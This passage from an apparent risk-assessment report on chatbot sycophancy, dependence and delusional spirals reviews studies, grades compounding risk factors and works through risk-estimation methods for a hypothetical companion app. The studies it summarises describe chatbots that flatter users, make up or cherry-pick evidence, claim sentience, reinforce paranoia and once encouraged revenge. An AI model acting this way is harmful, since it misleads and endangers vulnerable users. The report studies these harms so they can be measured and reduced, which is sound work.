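The experiments by Cheng and colleagues have two weaknesses. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so some of the people who felt less need to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot. The team found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so it compared approving replies with disapproving ones. Part of the difference may therefore come from the disapproval.

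Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several points of view without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or make them worse at seeing that person's side, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. The two teams asked different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that criticism explains some of what Cheng and colleagues found.

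### Three weeks of agreement

In their largest study, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks, randomly assigning them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Participants with a chatbot each had twelve conversations about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship or how little they were sleeping. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical agreement could do damage.

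| Outcome | Sycophantic chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
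| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
| Emotional well-being | No significant difference |

The two differences are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation each, but they fit the second path. People became more willing to take personal problems to the chatbot and slightly less satisfied with the people around them. They did not withdraw from those people, so the study supports the middle steps of the path but not the loss at the end.

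A likely explanation is that the chatbot raised people's standards. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by their chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction, but the researchers could not randomly assign how understood people felt, so the causal order is less certain than the drop itself. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem, and felt less need to talk about it further.

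The effects in daily use could be larger than these, because many current products retain information between conversations, while the chatbot in the three-week study retained none, and because people may use a product for years. The effects could also be smaller, because people don't usually consult a chatbot only about their most questionable plans.

The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, so extra protection only for isolated users would miss many of the people affected. Letting people choose a chatbot's style may also not help. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

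Sycophancy may also connect the two paths. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* surveyed learners and found that those who saw their AI tutor as more sycophantic also reported weaker control over their own studying. Weaker control was associated with more dependence on AI, which was in turn associated with less autonomy. A student who stops checking the AI's answers might in time feel unable to work without them. But these are associations, and students who already struggle to study alone may use AI more and get more agreement from it.

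### Why heavy use can be good for people

Chatbots do comfort people. Li and colleagues cite research in which people who used an AI companion for a week felt less lonely just after using it. Participants in the three-week study consistently felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than to the others. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, both power users and other users said that ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations. These findings don't show that people are less lonely a year later, but even brief relief is valuable.

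The same relief is also the third step on the path to dependence, so a team learns little from counting hours. Three people might each talk to a chatbot for two hours a day. One is practising Spanish before she moves abroad. Another is housebound and uses the chatbot in the afternoons, then rings his brother in the evenings. The third used to ring his own brother but has stopped. A rule based on hours would treat all three alike, and would miss someone who used the chatbot once and got a dangerous answer about medicine.

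Li and colleagues argue that an assessment team has to name the bad outcome before looking for a link with AI use. For dependence, the outcome might be lost sleep, a lost friendship, or distress whenever the service is down. The team also needs to ask what the person would otherwise be doing. If the third man would be talking to his brother, he loses something by using the chatbot, but if they had already fallen out and he would be lying awake alone, the chatbot may be the best company he has.

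A threat model should also distinguish harms that researchers have observed from those they only expect. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion-like AI, treats emotional reliance among some heavy users as an observed risk, and risks inferred from companies' incentives as hypotheses to test.

This approach would keep the team from deciding too early about the divorced woman who talks to Compass every night. The team can tell from her conversations that she is upset, that Compass comforts her and that she comes back, but not whether she has stopped talking to her friends, which is the lesser harm in the team's scope statement. Limiting her to half an hour a night might take away her comfort without restoring any of her friendships. The team could instead have Compass ask how her friends are and encourage her to call one, which would do her little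 harm if nothing is wrong. The team should also test that change on a random half of users, because some people may take the suggestion as a sign that Compass wants to be rid of them.

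## Finding which layers make each other worse

The woman who talks to Compass every night after her divorce may one day ask it whether to sell her house. If it gives her bad advice, she may act on it at once because Compass has comforted her for a year, while another user might check with a solicitor first. Attachment and bad advice belong to different layers, and a team that measured each in different users could underestimate the danger to her.

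Risk factors compound when together they cause more harm than a team would expect from their separate effects. People also use "compounding" loosely for anything that gets steadily worse, so the team needs a definition it can test.

### A definition that a team can test

The test compares four groups of users: people with neither risk factor, people with only factor A, people with only factor B, and people with both. The team also has to name the harm and the period, such as losing more than a month's income within a year. Suppose this share of each group comes to harm:

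| | Without factor B | With factor B |
|---|---|---|
| Without factor A | 1% | 3% |
| With factor A | 2% | 10% |

The baseline risk of harm is 1%. Factor A alone raises it to 2%, and factor B alone raises it to 3%. If the effects added up, 4% of people with both factors would come to harm. Multiplying the effects predicts 6%, because A doubles the risk and B triples it. The real figure is 10%, which is higher than either prediction, so the factors make each other worse.

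The two scales can disagree. A figure of 5% would be higher than adding predicts but lower than multiplying predicts, so the team should choose a scale before seeing the data. Adding is usually better for deciding whom to protect, because it measures how many cases of harm would be prevented. In the example, removing factor A from 1,000 people who also have factor B prevents 70 cases, compared with 10 among 1,000 people without factor B.

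Epidemiologists measure compounding on the additive scale with a figure called the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI. They divide each group's risk by the baseline risk, which here gives ratios of 2, 3 and 10, and then calculate:

RERI = (ratio for both) − (ratio for A only) − (ratio for B only) + 1 = 10 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 6

The formula adds 1 because subtracting both single-factor ratios removes the baseline twice. A RERI of zero means the two effects simply add up, and a negative one means the combination does less harm than the sum of the separate effects. A RERI of 6 means the combination causes extra harm equal to six times the baseline risk. Of 10,000 people with both factors, 1,000 come to harm: 100 would have been harmed anyway, factor A accounts for 100, factor B accounts for 200, and the other 600 cases arise only because the factors occur together.

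This reading assumes that the factors caused the differences between the groups. If people with both factors also tend to be poorer or sicker, the RERI could be positive without any compounding. Two factors can also often occur in the same people without making each other worse, though this overlap still affects an estimate of total harm.

### Accumulation and feedback loops

Harm accumulates when a risk is repeated many times, even if no second risk factor is involved. If each chatbot reply has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of harming the reader, about 63% of people who read 1,000 replies will be harmed at least once. Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* compares this pattern to a slow computer intrusion, in which each step is too small to set off an alarm.

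*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) models accumulation as movement through five stages. A user starts by treating the chatbot as a tool, then credits it with thoughts and feelings, adapts to its apparent social role, becomes attached to it in daily life, and finally lets it displace other people. Each reply can change the chance of moving up or down a stage.

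Researchers sometimes use "compound" for what this report calls accumulation. For example, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) says that repeated instances of acting on distorted beliefs "compound" because each leaves the person in a situation that suits them less.

In a feedback loop, an effect strengthens its own cause. For example, a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user comes back more suspicious, so the chatbot agrees more strongly.

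Each pattern needs its own test and remedy. Researchers test for accumulation by comparing short and long exposure to the same behaviour, and a company can respond by limiting the exposure. Researchers test for a loop by breaking one of its links, for instance by making the chatbot's replies independent of the user's opinion, and seeing whether the escalation stops. If two factors compound, the company may be able to keep them apart even if it cannot remove either one.

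### Grading the pairs

Strong evidence of compounding would come from an experiment that varied both factors among real people and compared their combined effect with their separate effects. We have no such evidence for any of these four pairs. In the table, "moderate" means that several methods support the same conclusion, "weak" means that at least one of the factors is associated with more harm in real use, and "speculative" means that there is little evidence beyond a plausible mechanism.

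| Pair | Grade | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy and a user's false belief | Moderate for a feedback loop, untested for compounding | Chat logs, simulated conversations and a mathematical model | Users who met the same flattery and came to no harm |
| Attachment and bad advice | Weak | More signs of harm when users are attached | A study of the two together |
| Vulnerability and long use | Weak | More signs of harm among vulnerable users and among heavy users | Random variation in use among vulnerable people and others |
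| Memory and personal disclosure | Speculative | A plausible mechanism | Measurements of any kind |

### Sycophancy and a user's false belief

In early 2025 an accountant called Eugene Torres, who had no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites his case as an example of a delusional spiral, in which long conversations with a chatbot leave someone highly confident of an outlandish belief. The Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 such cases when the paper was written.

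*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of human readers. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Most chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, although the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another.

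The logs show what a spiral looks like, but we can't tell from them whether the layers make each other worse, because every participant had reported harm and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. To calculate a risk, we would also need to know how many people received the same flattery and were fine.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used what appear to be almost the same logs to study who was influencing whom. In their statistical model, a delusional message can make later messages from the other party or the same one more delusional, and this effect fades over the following turns.

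| Route of influence | Strength of one push | Turns until half of it fades | Average influence across the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to the user's own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, where an increase of 0.69 doubles the odds that the next message endorses a delusion. Users' messages strongly influenced the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest influence overall, with an average of 1.09, which roughly triples the odds.

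Some psychiatrists suspect that these users would have spiralled anyway and built the chatbot into their delusions, as people once did with radio and television. The logs are some evidence against this, because Mehta and colleagues' model fitted them much worse without the chatbot's influence on the user. But the analysis shows only that the chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's later ones. Something missing from the logs, such as a week without sleep, could explain both. The labels are also rough, since human readers would have rejected about a third of the user messages that the software marked as delusional.

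The model cannot detect compounding either, because it adds the influences in log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds, and has no term for extra harm when two influences are strong at once.

A chatbot's earlier replies can influence its later ones. Testers usually check how a chatbot first responds to a deluded user, but Mehta and colleagues recommend also checking whether it can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. A team could do this by starting the test partway through a conversation in which the chatbot has already endorsed one.

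An experiment on real users would mean trying to induce delusions, which Mehta and colleagues rule out as unethical. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users instead. (A folie à deux is a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.) GPT-4o-mini played both sides of 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. The researchers varied how paranoid the user was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six personas, which ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

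Varying both sides at once is the right design for finding compounding. However, the main result is that each side influences the other, which is evidence of a loop. It doesn't establish whether a paranoid user and an encouraging chatbot together produce more paranoia than their separate effects predict. A language model acting as a paranoid person may also respond differently than a real paranoid person would. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in British mental health clinics, but they and their colleagues call many aspects of their account speculative.

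### How a rational, forewarned user can still spiral

It is tempting to think that a careful person would see through the flattery. Chandra and colleagues tested this idea with a simulated user who reasons perfectly. She wants to know whether vaccines are dangerous, and begins by thinking it as likely as not. In the simulation they are safe. Each conversation has up to 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

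1. The user voices an opinion. If she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
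4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

One report that vaccines are dangerous multiplies her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, which takes her from 50% to 60% sure. She is now more likely to voice that opinion, and a sycophantic chatbot will then support it again. Once she has heard twelve more reports for the false claim than against it, she is over 99% sure, which the researchers call a catastrophic spiral.

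The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot, but they happened in half of the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one. They also removed the feedback loop by simulating a chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This chatbot caused fewer spirals at every level, so false information alone doesn't explain the result.

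They then tried two safeguards. One stopped the chatbot from making things up, which reduced the number of spirals but didn't end them, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which truths to report. At least one of the two pieces of evidence supports the false belief 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), so the chatbot can often support it with something true.

The other safeguard was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, so that she estimated how sycophantic it was as the conversation went on. Spirals became much rarer, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher levels, she could detect the flattery more easily. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but he kept spiralling.

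The researchers varied two safeguards together: forewarning the user and limiting the chatbot to the truth. A forewarned user was more likely to spiral with a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than with one that could make things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. Adding a second safeguard therefore does not necessarily help.

Chandra and colleagues argue that real people can't be expected to resist better than a perfect reasoner. That holds only for people who get all their evidence from the chatbot, since the simulated user never asks a doctor or a friend. The model shows that a feedback loop is enough to mislead a rational person, but not how often this happens to real people.

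### Attachment and bad advice

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as holding inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not really one's own, or acting against one's values. Users' values are rarely clear from a transcript, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They had Claude models do the rating to protect users' privacy.

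Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, that a user had acted against their own values. Some people sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

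The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors": treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, reliance on it, and personal vulnerability. The potential for disempowerment mostly rose with the severity of each factor. Among conversations where that potential was at least moderate, signs of actual disempowerment also became more common as severity increased. Authority and attachment had the strongest links with these signs, which would make sense if attached users are more willing to act on bad advice.

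The evidence is weak because the main analysis takes the factors one at a time. Attached users may also be more vulnerable, and that vulnerability could explain the result. Some of the definitions also overlap. A user who takes many problems to the AI is classed as reliant, and a user who hands over many decisions to it is classed as at risk of distorted action, so some of the association follows from the definitions. Anthropic could learn more from the same data by comparing conversations that contain both attachment and bad advice with conversations that contain only one of them.

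In one case from Moore and colleagues' logs, a man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and said he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and then take revenge if he still wanted to. Without his attachment to her, he would have had no reason to want revenge. The paper gives two rates for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts across the logs, a third of cases in one place and 17% in another, so the overall rate is uncertain.

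Attachment can also change what the chatbot says. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. So affection that might make a user trust the chatbot more also tends to come just before false statements about what the chatbot is.

Some evidence goes against this pair. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people answered general knowledge questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's perceived intelligence predicted changes in their beliefs better than its perceived consciousness did. People may therefore accept wrong facts because a chatbot seems clever, whether or not they feel close to it. Advice about a marriage or a house could be different, but nobody seems to have tested this.

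### Vulnerability and long use

Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 of the conversations they analysed. These conversations had more potential for disempowerment than others, but this finding doesn't show whether long use is worse for vulnerable people than for everyone else.

Dohnány and colleagues give reasons why a user's vulnerability and heavy chatbot use might make each other worse. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it won't reject them, and then have fewer chances to test their ideas on other people. Isolated people may also talk to chatbots more often and for longer, so a team can't conclude that the two compound each other just because many heavy users are vulnerable.

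The researchers also say that the most isolated participants drove the bad outcomes in the OpenAI and MIT studies of ChatGPT. But those findings were only correlational, and the effects in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment were not concentrated among people with weak social ties. That result is a reason not to assume compounding, but it doesn't rule it out, because three weeks is a short time and weak ties are only one kind of vulnerability.

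Long conversations can also bring out faults in the model itself. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* altered three small open models by adding signals to their internal calculations that pushed each model towards seven or eight harmful traits at once, such as minimising distress and reinforcing paranoia. The models then received 112 texts by or about people, 62 of them involving a crisis, one sentence at a time. Another model scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The largest model averaged 4.6 before the changes and 1.8 after the strongest ones.

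The original models' scores stayed high throughout the conversations, while the altered models' scores dropped after the second turn. The harmful traits and the length of the conversation therefore seem to have done more damage together than separately. But the texts also revealed more about the crisis as they went on, so length may not be the cause. Some of the altered models' replies were partly incoherent, which may also have lowered their scores. The user's sentences were fixed in advance, so no feedback loop could form between the user and the model.

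The experiment doesn't show whether the traits make each other worse. Testing that would require comparing the harm from all the traits together with the harm from each one separately, but the main results give scores only for the full set.

### Memory and personal disclosure

Memory and disclosure might do little harm separately but a lot together, because a chatbot cannot use a secret that nobody has told it, and a secret matters less if the chatbot doesn't retain it after the conversation. The Compass team guarded against this by keeping users' remarks about debt away from the part of the system that recommends loans.

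There is little evidence beyond that argument. Picano and Niyato write that closeness encourages people to tell a chatbot things they would otherwise keep for friends or partners, and that empathic replies lead them to disclose even more. They take these claims from other research and don't measure them in their own experiments. Personalisation had a small effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, which is mild evidence against the two layers making each other worse, though those models knew far less about people than a companion app may.

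A company could test this pair cheaply by switching memory on for a random half of its users. It would have to watch for users in the other half who make their own substitute for memory. One user in Moore and colleagues' study asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into conversation after conversation.

### An experiment on attachment and bad advice

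Reani and Tian place one counselling reply in four of their five layers, but they don't assume that failures spread between layers. They want researchers to find out under what conditions simulated empathy confuses people about a chatbot's role, rather than whether it always does.

Attachment and bad advice would be a good pair to test first, because researchers could do it without making anyone ill. They could randomly assign adult volunteers to a warm or a plain version of a chatbot and ask them to talk to it about ordinary matters every day for two weeks. On the last day, each volunteer would receive £20 and ask the chatbot which of four savings accounts to put it in. The chatbot would give good advice to a random half of each group. It would recommend to the rest an account with a hidden £5 fee, which they could discover by reading the terms. Afterwards, the researchers would explain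 the deception and refund the fee.

| Version of the chatbot | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5% choose the account with the fee | 30% choose it |
| Warm | 6% choose it | ? |

With these invented figures, adding the effects predicts that 31% of people given bad advice by the warm chatbot will choose the account with the fee, and multiplying them predicts 36%. If 41% choose it, the factors compound on both scales, and the RERI is 2. The researchers would need about 440 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess of ten percentage points over the additive prediction. Detecting an excess of five points would take about four times as many, which may be one reason such experiments are rare.

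The researchers should also measure how attached people have become. If two weeks of warmth produce no attachment, a negative result would be weak evidence about people who have talked to a chatbot for a year. They should look closely at the people who got good advice, because warmth may make people follow all advice more readily, which would help them when the chatbot is right and hurt them when it is wrong.

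If the factors compound, Compass should drop the warm tone when it recommends a loan or an account, even if users like the warmth. It could stay warm when discussing a divorce, but it should answer a question about selling the house plainly and suggest seeing a solicitor. If the factors don't compound, the team can work on accuracy and attachment separately, and a plainer tone would do little to protect users from bad advice.

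## Estimating likelihood and severity

The savings-account experiment would need about 1,760 people to test one pair of risk factors, so the Compass team can't run a trial for every scenario. To decide what to work on first, the team has to estimate how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do.

### Likelihood-by-severity grids

The simplest method is a grid. The team scores each scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for severity, multiplies the scores, and starts with the highest result. These scores are invented:

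| Scenario | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm wording sells a user a dearer loan | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Compass keeps a user talking after she says goodbye | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Compass agrees with a user who wants to stop taking his heart medicine | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A team can fill in a grid in an afternoon, and it is often enough to separate urgent problems from trivial ones. But the last two scenarios get the same score, although one would make a user lose some sleep and the other could kill him. The scores only rank harms, so a harm with a severity of 5 may be thousands of times worse than one with a severity of 1, rather than five times worse.

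Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare several ways of combining likelihood and severity. Expected risk is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all the harms. On this measure, a rare disaster can look like a minor risk. With a severity-first approach, which they argue the AI Act implies, the team sets a severity threshold and estimates likelihood only for scenarios above it. A team that screened for likelihood first would drop the heart medicine scenario before considering its severity. Severity-first suits Compass's list of severe harms. The lesser harms need a separate list, ranked by their expected total, or the team would never assess them.

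Likelihood also depends on what the team counts as an event. Gasiola and colleagues point out that any one interaction with an AI system is unlikely to cause harm, but the chance of some interaction doing so within a year is much higher. A company that wants a low score can choose to rate single interactions, an example of what they call "risk hacking". It can also avoid collecting data, so that its records contain no harm. Finding no harm in 1,000 conversations doesn't mean the rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, the true rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of conversations checked, or 0.3%.

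Severity is no easier to agree on. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds, showing them each other's answers between rounds. Over-reliance ranked 8th when the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, but 20th by severity. The severity scale may partly explain the gap. Its top level meant harm such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and its ten areas of harm had no separate entry for psychological harm or damaged relationships. The two rankings also came from different groups, since experts rated severity only in their own fields. Manipulation has no rank of its own because the survey spread it over several categories. One of them, "dangerous capabilities", shared the highest severity rating but also covers weapons development.

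### Counting the people who come to harm

A team can replace scores with numbers by estimating how many people are left after each step of a scenario. Suppose Compass has 10 million weekly users, and the team wants to know how many lose more than three months' income because Compass endorsed a bad plan. All figures in this example are invented.

1. In a given week, 2% of users ask about a high-stakes decision, such as selling a house. That is 200,000 people.
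2. Compass endorses a bad plan for 1% of them, or 2,000 people.
3. Of those, 5% act on the endorsement and suffer the loss, which makes 100 people.

The risk is only 1 in 100,000 per user per week, but with 10 million users it would affect 5,200 people a year if different users are affected each week.

This calculation treats everyone as average. Suppose instead that a tenth of the 200,000, perhaps people who have just lost a job or a partner, have a 5% chance of getting a bad endorsement and a 20% chance of harm if they do. To keep the averages across all 200,000 at 1% and 5%, the other nine tenths must have lower rates:

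- chance of a bad endorsement = (1% − 0.1 × 5%) ÷ 0.9 = 0.56%
- chance of harm after one = (5% − 0.1 × 20%) ÷ 0.9 = 3.33%

| Group | People asking | Bad endorsements | Chance of harm after one | People who come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk tenth | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Everyone else | 180,000 | 1,000 | 3.33% | 33 |
| Total | 200,000 | 2,000 | | 233 |

The averages are the same as before, but the total has more than doubled because the people most likely to get bad advice are also the most likely to suffer from it. This can happen even if the two risks don't compound. A team that measured the 5% in a trial with a cross-section of users would underestimate the harm by more than half.

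The team can vary one input at a time to find out which matters most. In the simple version, doubling any input doubles the total, so the most important input is the one the team knows least about. The team can count high-stakes questions in Compass's logs and measure bad endorsements in tests, but it rarely learns who lost money afterwards.

| Input | Plausible range | People who come to harm each week |
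|---|---|---|
| Users with a high-stakes decision | 1.5% to 2.5% | 75 to 125 |
| Those who get a bad endorsement | 0.5% to 2% | 50 to 200 |
| Those who then come to harm | 1% to 20% | 20 to 400 |

The last input is therefore worth studying first, perhaps by contacting users some months later. The two-group version also helps the team compare fixes. Halving the bad endorsements for the high-risk tenth would prevent 100 cases a week, while halving them for everyone else would prevent about 17.

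### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events and conditions, with arrows from each one to those whose probability it affects. The team supplies a probability for each event or condition under every combination of the ones that point to it. In Compass's network, "recent crisis" would have arrows to both "gets a bad endorsement" and "comes to harm", so the calculation would give 233 people instead of 100. The team can also reason backwards from outcomes. If it learns that a user came to harm, the probability that the user was in the high-risk tenth rises from 10% to 86% (200 ÷ 233).

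A network can include alternative routes to the same harm. Suppose a fraudster who uses a chatbot has a 30% chance of winning someone's trust by feigning romantic interest and a 20% chance by posing as their bank. If the fraudster tries both and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%.

Networks soon become hard to fill in, because a box with ten yes-or-no boxes pointing to it needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. The arrows also can't form a circle, so a standard network can't directly represent a feedback loop, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. This is a serious limitation for a threat model that has to cover delusional spirals. The team can represent the loop by drawing a new set of boxes for each week, but then it has even more probabilities to estimate.

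### A six-step method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way to build such networks for AI risks. They developed it on cyber-attacks, and it has six steps:

1. Choose a few representative scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. Their cyber categories allow 560 combinations, far too many to model.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
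3. Estimate these numbers for a world without AI, using past incidents. This is the baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, mainly its scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each number from the range an expert considers plausible, calculates the yearly damage, and repeats this many times to produce a range of totals.

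In the fifth step, each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers, and the researchers combine them. This can take experts up to a month of part-time work for one scenario, so the researchers also tried using language models as simulated experts.

The companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyber-attack. In seven, the estimates suggested that the AI of the time increased the risk. Nine human experts worked through one scenario and disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts estimated a lower total risk than the humans did, with less uncertainty, which is worrying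 if a company wants to use simulated experts to save money.

The researchers also tested whether expert review catches mistakes. They secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with plenty of incident data.

### What carries over to manipulation

Murray and colleagues believe that their method also works for harmful manipulation, though they have tested it in depth only on cyber-attacks. It suits romance fraud well, since a team can estimate how many fraudsters there are, how many people each approaches, how often they succeed and how much they take. Dependence on a companion app is a much poorer fit, because there is no attacker to count and the harm builds up slowly. The researchers do not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that develop through cascading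 effects over time. A team could still use the same arithmetic but count exposed users instead of attacks, as in the Compass example.

Several of the method's inputs are missing for manipulation. The cyber researchers took their attack stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Jackson and colleagues write that manipulation has no equivalent catalogue. Joshi and colleagues collected 37 dark patterns, which are a start, but these are design choices rather than attack stages.

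The baseline is also harder to establish. People also take bad advice from friends and salesmen, and most of it, unlike fraud, leaves no record with a bank or the police. If 40 of the 100 people in the simple Compass example would have gone ahead with their plans anyway, Compass is responsible for 60 cases.

There is also no agreed unit of harm. The cyber models measure all harm in dollars, which would work for a bad loan but not for a lost friendship. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms that have no natural price. A team could also keep separate totals for money, health and relationships, and leave the trade-off between them to whoever makes the final decision.

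The tests are a less obvious problem. Murray and colleagues exclude any test in which another AI model marks the answers, because results stop being comparable when the marking model changes. That rule would exclude DarkBench and OpenAI's test for emotional reliance. A test that met the rule might still measure only how often a model tries to manipulate, not how often it succeeds.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable model of manipulation since. The review by Jackson and colleagues compares the two leading proposals, both of which use cyber-attacks as their worked example. However, the review concentrates on cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control, so it could have missed work on manipulation.

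### Real base rates

Some real figures exist for the early steps of a calculation like Compass's. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show possible signs of trouble in a given week. The internet ethicist Irina Raicu notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so these shares can be converted into numbers of people.

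| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. OpenAI also warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that software that detects something so rare will flag some people wrongly. As an illustration with invented error rates, suppose that 500 in every million users are unusually attached, and that the software finds 450 of them but also flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag about 1,450 people per million, or 0.145%, which is close to OpenAI's figure, but fewer than a third of them would be unusually attached. The software could also miss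 people who show no sign in what they type.

The figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of those in crisis would have been in crisis without it, and some may have got help from it. Estimating harm also requires knowing how often such users get a bad reply, but OpenAI reports only a change in that rate. It estimates that an update cut replies that broke its rules on emotional reliance by about 80% in real use. That would leave 10% of the relevant replies breaking the rules if 50% did before, or 1% if 5% did.

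The figures from Anthropic's Claude are slightly newer, and they count conversations instead of people. The 0.076% rate that Sharma and colleagues found for severe potential to distort beliefs could therefore affect many users or few. If every user had ten conversations a week and the risk were spread evenly, about a third of users would have at least one such conversation within a year. If instead these conversations all came from users whose every conversation was of this kind, the share would be 0.076%. A company could find out how many users are affected by linking each person's conversations, but this would reduce their privacy.

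Base rates also go out of date. Among conversations that users sent to Anthropic as feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unknown, and the change may only reflect who was sending feedback. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that estimated the problem from bad ratings would probably underestimate it.

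### False precision

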